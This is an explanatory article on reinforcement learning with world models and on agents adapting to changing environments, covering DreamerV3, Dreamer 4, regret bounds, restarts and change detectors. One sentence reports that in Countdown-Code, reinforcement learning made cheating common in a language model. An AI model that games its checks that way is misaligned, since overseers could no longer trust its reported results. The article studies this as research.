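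DreamerV3 uses its world model mainly for practice. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks that learn at the same time. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. It also learns to reconstruct the observation, so it can learn even when rewards are rare. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates their returns.

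DreamerV3 trains its actor and critic on simulated sequences that start from recorded moments and last only 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of play in the video game Minecraft. The critic estimates the reward from later steps, so the model doesn't have to predict a whole half-hour episode. In the real game, the actor chooses actions without simulating future steps.

The team used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and trained each agent on a single graphics processor. An earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gives these scores:

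| Benchmark | Experience | DreamerV3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, median | 200 million frames | 830% | MuZero, 693% |
| 26 Atari games, mean | 400,000 frames, about 2 hours | 125% | IRIS, 105% |
| 30 tasks in 3D worlds, mean | 100 million steps | 71% | IMPALA, 66% with ten times the experience |
| 16 games with random levels | 50 million steps | 66 | PPG, 65 |

The percentages use the human scale, and the 3D average caps each task at 100. MuZero's own paper reports a higher score, 731 per cent, so DreamerV3's lead on the full Atari set may be smaller than it looks. On the two-hour test, an agent called EfficientZero scored 190 per cent, but with altered game settings.

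Learning a model takes extra computing time. PPO, a widely used model-free method, ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 in a typical configuration, as long as the simulator was fast enough. Where simulated trials take very little time and computation, a designer may prefer the simpler method.

A model also doesn't solve exploration. DreamerV3 scored 0 on Deep Sea, a version of the boat and treasure chest problem, while a method designed for deep exploration scored a perfect 1. DreamerV3 can practise only with what its model has learned, and it had never reached the treasure.

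### Diamonds in Minecraft

To find a diamond in Minecraft, a player must obtain a series of items, starting with a log and ending with an iron pickaxe and the diamond. DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 such items in an episode. Each episode took place in a new random world and lasted up to 30 minutes.

All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond in Minecraft within 100 million steps, the equivalent of almost 2,800 full episodes. None of the three model-free methods in the comparison found any. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. The agent needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, Danijar Hafner told Scientific American (2025), while an expert needs 20 to 30 minutes.

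Hafner and colleagues say that DreamerV3 learned "from scratch", meaning without human demonstrations, but it had other human help. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button for hundreds of steps, which a random policy has about a 1 in $10^{560}$ chance of doing, so the researchers made blocks break faster. They also provided single actions for crafting items, and the 12 rewards marked the steps to the diamond.

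### When the customer moves

Suppose the robot has always turned left at a junction to reach its customer, but the customer has moved to the street on the right. Only the reward's location has changed. If the company sends the new address, a robot that plans with a model can update the reward's location in the model and recalculate its route before leaving the depot.

A robot that stores only action values has no such entry to edit. Suppose it estimates the value of turning left at 10 and of turning right at 0. With a step size of 0.5, failed deliveries lower the estimate for left to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, but never below 0, so the robot turns right only when it happens to explore. Even after that, the updated values spread back toward the depot only one step per trip. The designer can avoid this by making the address part of the state and training on many addresses, so that a change of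 address alters the state the robot observes while the rules stay the same.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) turned this difference into a test, based on experiments with rodents and people. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a simplified version, in which the agent first learns a task with two possible end points. The reward then changes so that the end point the agent did not prefer becomes better from most places. The agent can gather new experience only near the end point it used to prefer, but it must now choose the other one from everywhere else.

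*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) points out that most agents, with or without a model, can adapt if they revisit the whole environment. Researchers instead associate models with the ability to apply what an agent learns in one part of the environment to distant parts.

An agent with a model may still not respond instantly when the reward changes. DreamerV3 chooses actions with its actor network, which would need training on the new reward before the agent's behaviour changed. The model must also learn the new reward, which is harder if its training data still contains many records of the old one.

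### When a road closes

When a road closes, the robot's model becomes wrong. The robot plans a route along the closed road and has to stop at the barrier. It will keep making the same plan until it corrects the model.

A robot that averages over a long record will be slow to register the road's closure, whether it stores a model or action values, as it was slow to adjust when the lorries arrived. A model helps only after the robot has registered the closure, because correcting one entry then lets it replan every route that used the road.

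*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) extends the LoCA test with a version in which the results of actions change as well as the rewards.

Planning also tends to favour options that the model overrates. If 50 routes each take 20 minutes, but the model wrongly predicts that one takes 5 by going through a wall, the planner will choose that route every time, even though the model is right about 98 per cent of the routes. Errors that make an option look worse than it is can last even longer. If the model still marks a reopened road as closed, the robot will never plan to use it and will discover the change only if it explores.

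Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, measured how serious such errors are. They trained five model-based agents to play Pong, froze each agent's final model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. They then tested the new policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | Policy trained in the frozen model |
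|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The frozen models made obvious mistakes when an unfamiliar policy played inside them. Balls vanished, changed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off the paddle. Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, but the pattern also held across 26 Atari games. For the four agents they tested, the new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of those games.

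One explanation is that such poor models can produce good players largely because the agent keeps correcting them, which is step four of the loop. When an agent exploits a model's error, it fails in the real game and collects data exactly where the model was wrong. To test this explanation, the researchers froze the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER got worse by less, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results had no clear pattern. Continual correction therefore explains only part of how these agents play well with poor models.

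Another approach is to keep simulated experience out of the value estimates. In *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), the agent learns its policy and action values only from real steps, and uses the model to search for good actions before it acts. A bad prediction can still lead to a bad choice, but the agent doesn't learn from the prediction as if it had happened. This method outperformed earlier ones on two sets of simulated robot manipulation tasks.

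### Does a capable agent need a model?

Learning only a policy avoids these problems only to a limited extent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy already contains an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone trained it to have one.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes must never change. The agent receives a goal as input, which is either a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

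The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot must wait at a red light 100 times, returning to a red light after each wait. It can meet its goal in two ways, and its first action commits it to one of them:

- turn left, and then see the light go green at most $r$ times;
- turn right, and then see the light go green more than $r$ times.

The light goes green after one wait in five, so about 20 changes are likely. A competent robot turns right if $r$ is 10 and left if $r$ is 30. An observer who raises $r$ one step at a time finds that the robot switches at 20, which reveals the probability of 0.2. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the whole model without looking inside the robot's network.

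An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet when the two are close, so the estimate is less exact. If the true probability is $P$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the traffic light, with $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 0.06 when $n = 100$ and about 0.02 when $n = 1{,}000$. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain better models.

The bound can be larger than the probability of a rare event. If an action causes a skid one time in 1,000, the bound at $n = 100$ is almost 0.005, about five times that probability. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned anything about skidding.

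The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with one narrow goal. A robot that always delivers to the same door can follow a fixed list of turns, and nobody could work out from the list where other turns lead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the transition probabilities, even if it performs perfectly.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, which removes a main reason for avoiding models. But the proof shows only that the information is present in the policy. It doesn't show that the agent plans with it, or that training an explicit model is more efficient than letting one develop as a by-product. Because the theorem assumes fixed probabilities, it covers new goals in the same world but not changes to the world's rules. They note that adapting to new environments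 requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of causes.

An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions recovered the model with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, act partly at random or have less general abilities. The model that an observer can extract from a randomised agent is less accurate.

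### Starting from what people have done

Demonstrations help because a small improvement at each step compounds over a long task. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices. If an agent that copies people makes each choice correctly 80 per cent of the time, it opens the lock about once in 87 attempts. At 90 per cent, it succeeds about once in eight, which gives reward learning successes to reinforce. But if the demonstrators always made the same mistake at one position, an agent that copies them perfectly will never open the lock.

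*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) combined demonstrations with a learned model. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. First, a world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent then learned to copy the players' actions, and finally improved through reinforcement learning inside the model, with a penalty for straying too far from the copied behaviour.

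The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, with a fixed sequence of prompts to guide it from one item to the next. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent that started from Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model and only copied the players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent and found no diamonds. Practice inside the learned model helped most with the hardest items.

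Dreamer 4 succeeded without correcting its model from its own experience, which seems to conflict with the Pong results. It probably helped that its model learned from much more varied data and that the penalty kept the agent close to situations that people had recorded. The model was also good enough for a person playing inside it to complete 14 of 16 building and other tasks, although its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds.

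Recordings of actions are expensive to collect, but the model needed few of them. With all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, its predictions improved 85 per cent as much as they did with the full action data on one measure of image quality, and just as much on another. Designers may therefore be able to get most of a model's knowledge from ordinary video, which is plentiful.

Training on earlier data helps language models even more. If a system picked each of 50 word fragments at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of producing one particular answer would be about 1 in $10^{235}$, too low for reward learning ever to start. A model already trained on human text might produce a correct answer once in 100 attempts, which is frequent enough for reward learning to work.

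### Does reward learning add abilities to a language model?

Reward learning may not teach a model anything new if it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) presents evidence for this view from language models trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The original models could already generate the reasoning that the trained models used. As training continued, the range of problems that a model could solve often narrowed. Six popular training algorithms had similar results.

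Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem on 30 per cent of attempts and another on 2 per cent, and after training it solves them on 95 and 0 per cent. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 16 to almost 48 per cent. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

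The 2025 study found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning. In *Countdown-Code*, reinforcement learning made cheating common after only a few cheats had been copied, which also fits the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies behavior a model already has.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reward learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training follows a curriculum. With the lock, for example, a trainer could enter the first 19 choices correctly and leave only the last to the agent. Once the agent had learned it, the trainer would leave the last two, and so on. The agent would need about two attempts at each stage, or 40 in all, to learn a sequence that it would otherwise find once in a million attempts.

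Whether reward learning gave the agent a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the original model is allowed. The agent could always have produced the sequence by chance, and a language model gives almost any text some probability. If any chance of success counts as an ability, reward learning could never add one. In practice, however, an answer that appears once in a million attempts is out of reach for most users. The 2025 results are good evidence that the methods tested mostly made existing answers more reliable, but they don't show that every form of reward learning has this limit.

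A developer can check which case applies by sampling the model's answers before training. If a few in 100 are correct, reward learning has correct answers to reinforce. If none of several thousand are correct, the developer will probably need easier versions of the task, demonstrations or a stronger model to learn from.

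## Adjusting when the rules of the environment change

When the rules of its environment change, an agent has to stop relying on old results, and it also has to notice changes in options it no longer uses.

The delivery robot's choice between two routes shows how these tasks differ. The robot earns 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one, so a route's value is its on-time rate. The robot was on time on 80 of its 100 trips on Route A. Route B's on-time rate is 60 per cent, and the robot estimates it correctly.

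### When the route in use gets worse

Roadworks now cut route A's on-time rate to 20 per cent. If the robot averages all its trips on A, its expected estimate after $n$ more trips is

$$\frac{80 + 0.2\,n}{100 + n}$$

This falls below 0.6, the value of B, after 51 trips. With a constant step size of 0.1, the expected estimate is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9^n$, which falls below 0.6 after only 4 trips.

The drawback of a constant step is a noisier estimate. While A's rate holds steady at 80 per cent, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.09, against 0.04 for the average of 100 trips. Three late deliveries in a row lower the constant-step estimate from 0.8 to 0.58, which makes B look better. Such a run happens about once in 155 trips even when nothing is wrong on route A.

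For an on-time rate $p$ and a step size $\alpha$, the standard deviation settles at

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\;p\,(1-p)}$$

An estimate with a step size of 0.1 is therefore as noisy as an average of 19 trips, and one with a step size of 0.02 is as noisy as an average of 99. With a step size of 0.02, the robot needs 21 trips to rank A below B, so it can match the precision of its plain average and still react more than twice as fast. However, an estimate with a constant step size eventually stops becoming more precise, while a plain average keeps improving for as long as the rules stay fixed.

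### When an unused route gets better

Suppose instead that A stays at 80 per cent and B improves to 95. A robot that always takes the route with the higher estimate never detects the improvement, whatever its step size, because it gets no new results from B. If it takes B on 5 per cent of trips, with a step size of 0.1, it needs 9 tries on average to raise B's estimate above 0.8. That takes about 180 trips, during which it makes about 26 more late deliveries than a robot that switched to B at once.

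Trying B more often shortens the delay but costs more while B is still the worse route. If the robot takes B on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its trips, it loses $0.2\,\varepsilon$ deliveries per trip before the improvement. Afterwards the delay costs roughly $1.35/\varepsilon$. If the improvement comes after 2,700 trips, the total is about

$$540\,\varepsilon + \frac{1.35}{\varepsilon}$$

which is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is 5 per cent. If the improvement comes after 10,800 trips, the best fraction is 2.5 per cent. The right amount of checking thus depends on how often the world changes, which the designer may not know.

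Even if every trip on B took exactly the same time until B changed, so that one try measured it perfectly, the robot would still have to go back to learn that B had improved. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) analyses this problem for repeated choices among options and finds that low noise makes estimation easier, but the agent must still monitor options that may improve unobserved.

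### Procedures for keeping up

A sliding window averages only the most recent results. For route A, a window of 19 trips gives an estimate as noisy as one with a constant step size of 0.1, and it takes 7 trips after the roadworks begin to rank A below B. After 19 trips, the window contains no results from before the roadworks, whereas the constant-step estimate still gives those older results a total weight of 13.5 per cent.

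Discounting multiplies the weight of every stored result by a factor such as 0.99 after each trip, whichever route the robot took. For a route in constant use, this works much like a constant step size. But discounting also reduces the weight of evidence about unused routes, which leads an optimistic agent to try those routes again.

Suppose the robot adds a bonus of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ to each route's estimate, where $n$ is the total weight of that route's results. Route A's results weigh 80 and route B's weigh 20, so A scores about 0.86 and B scores 0.71. After about 160 trips on A, B's weight has shrunk to 4, its score has risen to 0.85, and the robot tries it. If that delivery is on time, B's score rises to 0.90 and the robot takes B again immediately, whereas a robot that tries B at random waits another 20 trips on average. A window that covers the latest trips on all routes also removes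 old evidence about routes the robot isn't taking.

After a fixed number of steps, a scheduled restart erases everything the agent has learned. Designers can apply it to almost any learning method built for fixed rules. But it discards useful knowledge if the rules haven't changed, and if they change just after a restart, the agent must wait almost a full interval for the next one.

Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that, when an agent chooses among options in a problem without states, periodic restarts, sliding windows and discounting can all achieve the best possible worst-case growth rate of regret. A designer can therefore choose among these methods on practical grounds, such as memory and ease of tuning.

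A change detector adjusts the learner only when the results suggest that something has changed. For example, the robot could keep a score for route A that rises by 1 after a late delivery and falls by 1 after an on-time one, but never drops below 0. When the score reaches 6, the robot declares a change and learns the route's value from scratch. If A's on-time rate drops to 20 per cent, the alarm comes after about 9 trips on average. If nothing changes, a false alarm comes about once in 9,000 trips. Setting the alarm at 3 cuts the delay to between 4 and 5 trips but raises the false alarm rate to about one in 135 trips. Small changes take much longer to detect. With the alarm at 6, the robot needs about 125 trips to notice a drop from 80 to 60 per cent.

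An agent can also forecast changes before they happen. Suppose A's rate falls by half a percentage point on every trip, reaching 60 per cent after 40 trips. An estimate with a step size of 0.1 trails the true rate by about ten trips. A robot that has recognised the trend can correct for this lag and switch routes on time. But if the decline stops at 70 per cent, the forecast keeps falling for a while, and the robot may abandon A even though it is still the better route.

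| Procedure | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step size | Gradual change in options the agent keeps using | The estimates never settle |
| Sliding window | Change that makes old results misleading | The best length depends on the speed of change |
| Discounting | Gradual change, combined with optimism | The best factor depends on the speed of change |
| Scheduled restart | Frequent change of roughly known size | It discards knowledge that is still correct |
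| Change detection | Rare, large jumps | It can miss small changes and changes in unused options |
| Forecasting | Drift that follows a pattern | It misleads the agent when the pattern breaks |

### How much reward change must cost

Dynamic regret gives these procedures a common measure. If $\mu_t^*$ is the expected reward of the best option at step $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the expected reward of the option the agent chose, then the dynamic regret over $T$ steps is

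$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu_t^* - \mu_t\big)$$

A bound on this sum needs a limit on how much the world can change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use a variation budget $V$. At each step, they take the largest change in any option's expected reward, and they require these changes to add up to no more than $V$:

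$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \big|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\big| \le V$$

Route A's drop from 80 to 20 per cent uses 0.6 of the budget. If route B later rises from 60 to 95 per cent, that uses another 0.35. The budget limits the total amount of change, whether from sudden jumps or slow drift, but not when it happens.

Besbes and colleagues proved that with $K$ options, the best achievable regret in the worst case is of the order of

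$$(K V)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of $K$. Ignoring constants and the number of options, an agent that acts for a million steps loses about 1 per cent of the maximum reward per step with a budget of 1, and about 10 per cent with a budget of 1,000.

The proof constructs a world that is as hard as possible to follow. It divides time into blocks of $\Delta$ steps. In each block, one randomly chosen option is better than the others by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, chance variation hides the difference, and no agent can reliably find the better option before the block ends. The agent then loses about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per block, or $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ overall. Shorter blocks would increase this loss, but they also use more of the budget, because there are $T/\Delta$ changes of size $\varepsilon$. The shortest block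 that the budget allows is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ steps long, which gives a total loss of $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

Over a million steps, this world has 100 blocks of 10,000 steps if the budget is 1, and the better option leads by 0.01. If the budget is 1,000, it has 10,000 blocks of 100 steps, and the lead is 0.1. These leads equal the losses of 1 and 10 per cent.

Scheduled restarts can match this rate. Besbes and colleagues' algorithm, Rexp3, restarts a standard learner at intervals that depend on the budget. With two options and a million steps, it restarts about every 11,000 steps for a budget of 1 and about every 110 for a budget of 1,000. In simulations with a fixed budget of 3, Rexp3's regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted two-thirds power.

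A few large jumps are easier to handle than the same total change spread over many small ones. Besbes and colleagues note that when the best option changes only a fixed number of times, earlier methods that use this knowledge have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, that is an average regret of about 0.1 per cent per step, again ignoring constants. But those methods can fail completely if the number of changes grows with time. A designer who knows that changes are rare should use that knowledge, since the general bound also covers much harder environments.

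### Why states make change harder to follow

The robot can check both of its routes in two trips, but in an environment with states, it may need many actions to reach the place where something changed. A small environment with 20 states, 10 actions and trips of 20 steps has 4,000 combinations of state, action and step to check if the rules can differ between steps. Each trip samples 20 of them, so even if random actions reached every state equally often, the robot would need 200 trips to sample each combination once on average.

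Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, quote a lower bound on dynamic regret for environments with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It is of the order of

$$(S A\,\Delta_T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

where the budget $\Delta_T$ now includes changes in transition probabilities as well as rewards. With 20 states and 10 actions, the losses of 1 and 10 per cent over a million steps become about 6 and 58 per cent, ignoring constants.

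Local changes can also affect distant states. When a bridge closes, the value of every state whose best route crossed it falls. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied the computation needed to keep the best achievable value up to date over a series of such changes, even when the agent knows exactly what has changed. They proved that altering two transition probabilities for one action in one state can require almost as many operations as there are combinations of state, action and step. By their argument, starting again may then be as good as repairing the old solution.

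However, the proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer needs to solve certain logic problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a weaker hypothesis is false, which refutes the strong one too, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem therefore no longer shows that updates must be slow. That conclusion may still be true, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as the blog also points out. Nobody has used the refutation to show that updates can be fast.

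However, they show that when the only change is a newly available action, such as crossing a new bridge, an agent can update an approximate solution in time that does not grow with the number of states. The time depends on the length of the task and the accuracy the agent needs.

### Better restarts

RestartQ-UCB, a version of Q-learning for changing environments, restarts on a schedule. Each restart resets every action value to the theoretical maximum return, which makes the agent explore again but discards what it has learned. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to reduce this waste.

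A partial restart raises each value only by the most it could have changed. If the agent has learned that an action is worth 1 and the variation budget allows a change of 0.35, the value restarts at 1.35, even if the theoretical maximum is 5. The agent then needs far fewer bad experiences to rule the action out again. The method requires a good estimate of the budget, and a cautious overestimate makes it closer to a full restart.

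With adaptive restarts, an agent relearns the task only when it estimates that doing so will increase its total reward. It measures how many episodes it first needed to learn the task and uses that number as a unit of time. Suppose it earned a reward of 100 in the first unit, while it was learning, has earned up to 400 per unit since, and now earns 250 per unit. With $n$ units left, its estimated reward is $250n$ if it carries on and $100 + 400(n-1)$ if it restarts, so it restarts if more than two units remain.

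A selective restart changes only the action values on recorded paths to a place where the agent's results suggest the environment has changed.

Nonaka and colleagues tested these ideas on small random environments and on a combination-lock task that rarely gives a reward. Compared with RestartQ-UCB, partial and adaptive restarts together cut dynamic regret by 74 per cent in the random environments and by 45 per cent in the lock task with sudden changes. Selective restarts, combined with a different base learner, cut it by 91 per cent in the lock task.

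These are large gains, but the tests had only five actions and five steps per episode, and the researchers repeated each trial only five times. The 91 per cent gain is also partly due to the change of learner. After thousands of episodes, the selective method began to drift from the best policy, so its advantage might shrink in longer runs. In the same comparison, RestartQ-UCB worked best with its exploration bonus set to zero, which invalidates its theoretical guarantee.

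Nonaka and colleagues also acknowledge that adaptive restarts would miss a change that does not lower the agent's reward. A change on route B is an example, because the robot keeps earning 80 per cent on A and nothing triggers a restart. They suggest adding occasional scheduled restarts, which would make the robot check B even without an alarm.

### Better detection

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, address the same gap with probing episodes. Their method runs an ordinary learner most of the time, but at intervals it takes random actions for a whole episode and uses the results only to look for changes. It keeps separate records of the rewards and next states that follow each action in each state. When a statistical test finds a shift in any of these records, the learner restarts from scratch.

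A good learner gradually stops taking actions that look bad, which would leave the detector with no recent data about them. Probing separately from learning keeps providing this data, but it causes some poor episodes.

Gerogiannis and colleagues mainly criticize MASTER, an earlier method that also needs no advance knowledge of the changes. MASTER detects changes by checking whether rewards are too low to be consistent with its learner's regret guarantee. Such guarantees are very loose, so they calculate that MASTER would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes in an environment with states before its detector could trigger. They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound and believe the error cannot be fixed.

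For environments whose rules change suddenly $N$ times in $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, they proved that every method has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N T}$$

Quadrupling the number of changes doubles the unavoidable loss. With 20 states, 10 actions, 20 steps per episode, a million episodes and ten changes, the formula gives a loss of about 20 per cent of the maximum reward, ignoring constants.

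DARLING matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, under two conditions. Random actions must reach every state with some minimum probability at each step, and the changes must be far enough apart for the detector to collect enough samples. A street that the robot can enter only after a long sequence of correct turns could easily violate the first condition.

In simulations, DARLING did well even when these conditions failed. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it on ten benchmarks for 50,000 episodes each, with an average of up to 659 changes per run. It collected more total reward than any competing method in every scenario, including those with gradual drift. DARLING used a different base learner from RestartQ-UCB, so some of its lead over that method may not come from detection. Its lead over MASTER is easier to interpret, because MASTER's detector could not trigger within the length of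 the experiment.

Guarantees for detectors usually assume that each change is large enough to detect. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) instead examines what happens when a detector reacts late or misses a change. A missed change can also distort later estimates. If route A falls from 80 to 70 per cent unnoticed, the robot's record mixes results from before and after the change, which gives it a misleading baseline for judging the next one.

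### Agents that never start a new episode

Most of these results concern episodes with fixed rules, so an agent can make several observations before anything changes. Jali and colleagues studied an agent that runs continuously and tries to maximise its average reward per step in an environment whose rules may change at every step. Their method adjusts a policy directly. It updates the policy with a smaller step size than the action values, and restarts both the policy and the action values on a schedule.

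The variation budget determines all three settings. For a million steps, their formulas give the following values, again without constants:

| Budget | Step size for values | Step size for policy | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 | about 3,200 |

The method's regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{S A}\;\Delta_T^{1/6}\,T^{5/6}$$

If we ignore the numbers of states and actions, that is a loss of about 10 per cent per step at a budget of 1 and about 32 per cent at a budget of 1,000. The lower bound gives 1 and 10 per cent respectively. With 20 states and 10 actions, the guarantee exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first 8 million steps, even at a budget of 1.

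Jali and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from their analysis and that the method performs better than its bound. In simulations on an artificial problem, the method performed about as well as three established methods with better guarantees.

They also offer a version for designers who don't know the budget. It divides the run into stretches, 100 of them for a million steps, and tries different settings in different stretches. A second learner treats each group of settings as an option and favors those that have earned high rewards. The regret grows at the same rate as when the designer supplies the correct budget. In some other problems, not knowing the budget does more harm. For choices without noise, Zhang shows that a single policy that isn't given the budget must incur a penalty relative to policies that are, and that this penalty grows at least as fast as the fourth root of $T$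 divided by the number of options.

### Using patterns in the change

The lower bounds allow every action in every state to change independently, but real changes are often related. Rain, for instance, slows traffic on many streets at once, and a single number for the storm's intensity could describe much of the effect.

In *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Dam (2025) assumes that a small number of factors, $K$, drive most changes in the transition probabilities, and that occasional local shocks, such as a burst water pipe, account for the rest. The algorithm estimates the factors from recent changes, forecasts each one with standard time-series methods, and combines the forecasts with its observations.

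The regret from the shared factors grows as $D\sqrt{KT}$, where $D$ is the longest average time the agent needs to get from one state to another. With three factors instead of 200 separate state-action combinations, this part of the regret is much smaller than it would be without the pattern. This growth rate is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound, which applies only when the change has no known structure.

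The full bound is weaker than the headline rate of $\sqrt{T}$ because it also contains terms that grow in proportion to the variation budget multiplied by the length of the periods between the algorithm's updates to its plan. If those periods last 1,000 steps and the reward budget is 1,000, one term alone reaches a million, which is the most an agent could lose in a million steps. Dam's limit on the error of a one-step forecast is at least as large as the change itself, so it doesn't prove that forecasting beats assuming that tomorrow will be like today. Forecasting may still help in practice, but a designer should compare it with that assumption on past data.

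### When tracking is impossible

If the variation budget grows in proportion to time, so does the best possible regret, and the loss per step never shrinks. Suppose a coin toss before each trip decides which of two routes is clear and which is blocked. A robot that always took the clear route would always be on time, but any robot that must choose before seeing the result will be late half the time, however it learns. Besbes and colleagues mention a less extreme case, in which expected rewards drift randomly by similar amounts throughout the run.

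An agent can also fail because the rules change too quickly, even if they are otherwise simple. Suppose route A alternates between 80 and 20 per cent every four trips, while B stays at 60. A robot that always knew A's condition could average 70 per cent. A robot that needs four trips to react would use A mostly at the wrong times and do better by always taking B. It could forecast the switches if they were perfectly regular, but if their timing is random, it needs an outside signal, such as a traffic report.

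In such cases, low dynamic regret may be the wrong target. Jali and colleagues cite an argument that this measure encourages too much exploration, because it compares the agent with one that always knows the current best option. Information about route A is worth little if it will be out of date by the next trip. Predictive sampling, an alternative method, gives lower priority to information that soon loses its value.

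Also, no detector can register changes in places the agent never observes, such as an improvement on a street the robot can't reach. These bounds assume that the changes don't depend on the robot's policy, so they don't cover drivers who adapt to it.

### Testing recovery

A designer can test an agent by changing the environment in a simulator. Because the designer chose the change, they can work out the best policy before and after it, at least in a small environment. They can then usefully measure how far the reward drops, how long the agent takes to get close to the new best reward and stay there, and how much dynamic regret it accumulates during that time.

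The two routes show why a test needs all three. The table gives expected results for estimates with a step size of 0.1, except in the first row. It lists how many trips the robot needs to rank the routes correctly. The robot tries the other route only where noted.

| Imposed change | Agent | Immediate drop | Trips needed | Late deliveries due to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A falls to 20% | Plain average | 60 points | 51 | 20.4 |
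| A falls to 20% | Constant step | 60 points | 4 | 1.6 |
| B rises to 95% | Constant step | None | Never | 0.15 per trip, without end |
| B rises to 95% | Constant step, B on 5% of trips | None | About 180 | About 26 |

A designer who checked only for a drop in reward would give the third agent a perfect score. Every test should therefore include an improvement to an option the agent has stopped using.

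*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) presents MORPHIN, a Q-learning agent that detects changes by monitoring its total reward per episode. When it detects a change, it keeps its action values but explores as much as it did at the start. It also raises its learning rate whenever a result differs greatly from its estimate, so it quickly overwrites values that have become wrong.

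In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in a corner of a nine-by-nine grid, and the goal moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. Over 1,000 trials, MORPHIN needed an average of 136 episodes to recover from the first move, while ordinary Q-learning needed 256. MORPHIN also recovered from the next two moves, in 175 and 168 episodes, but ordinary Q-learning did not recover from either within the 300 episodes available.

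The comparison favours MORPHIN because the ordinary agent explored less and less throughout the run. An agent that explored at a constant rate would have been a stronger baseline and would have made the detector's contribution clearer.

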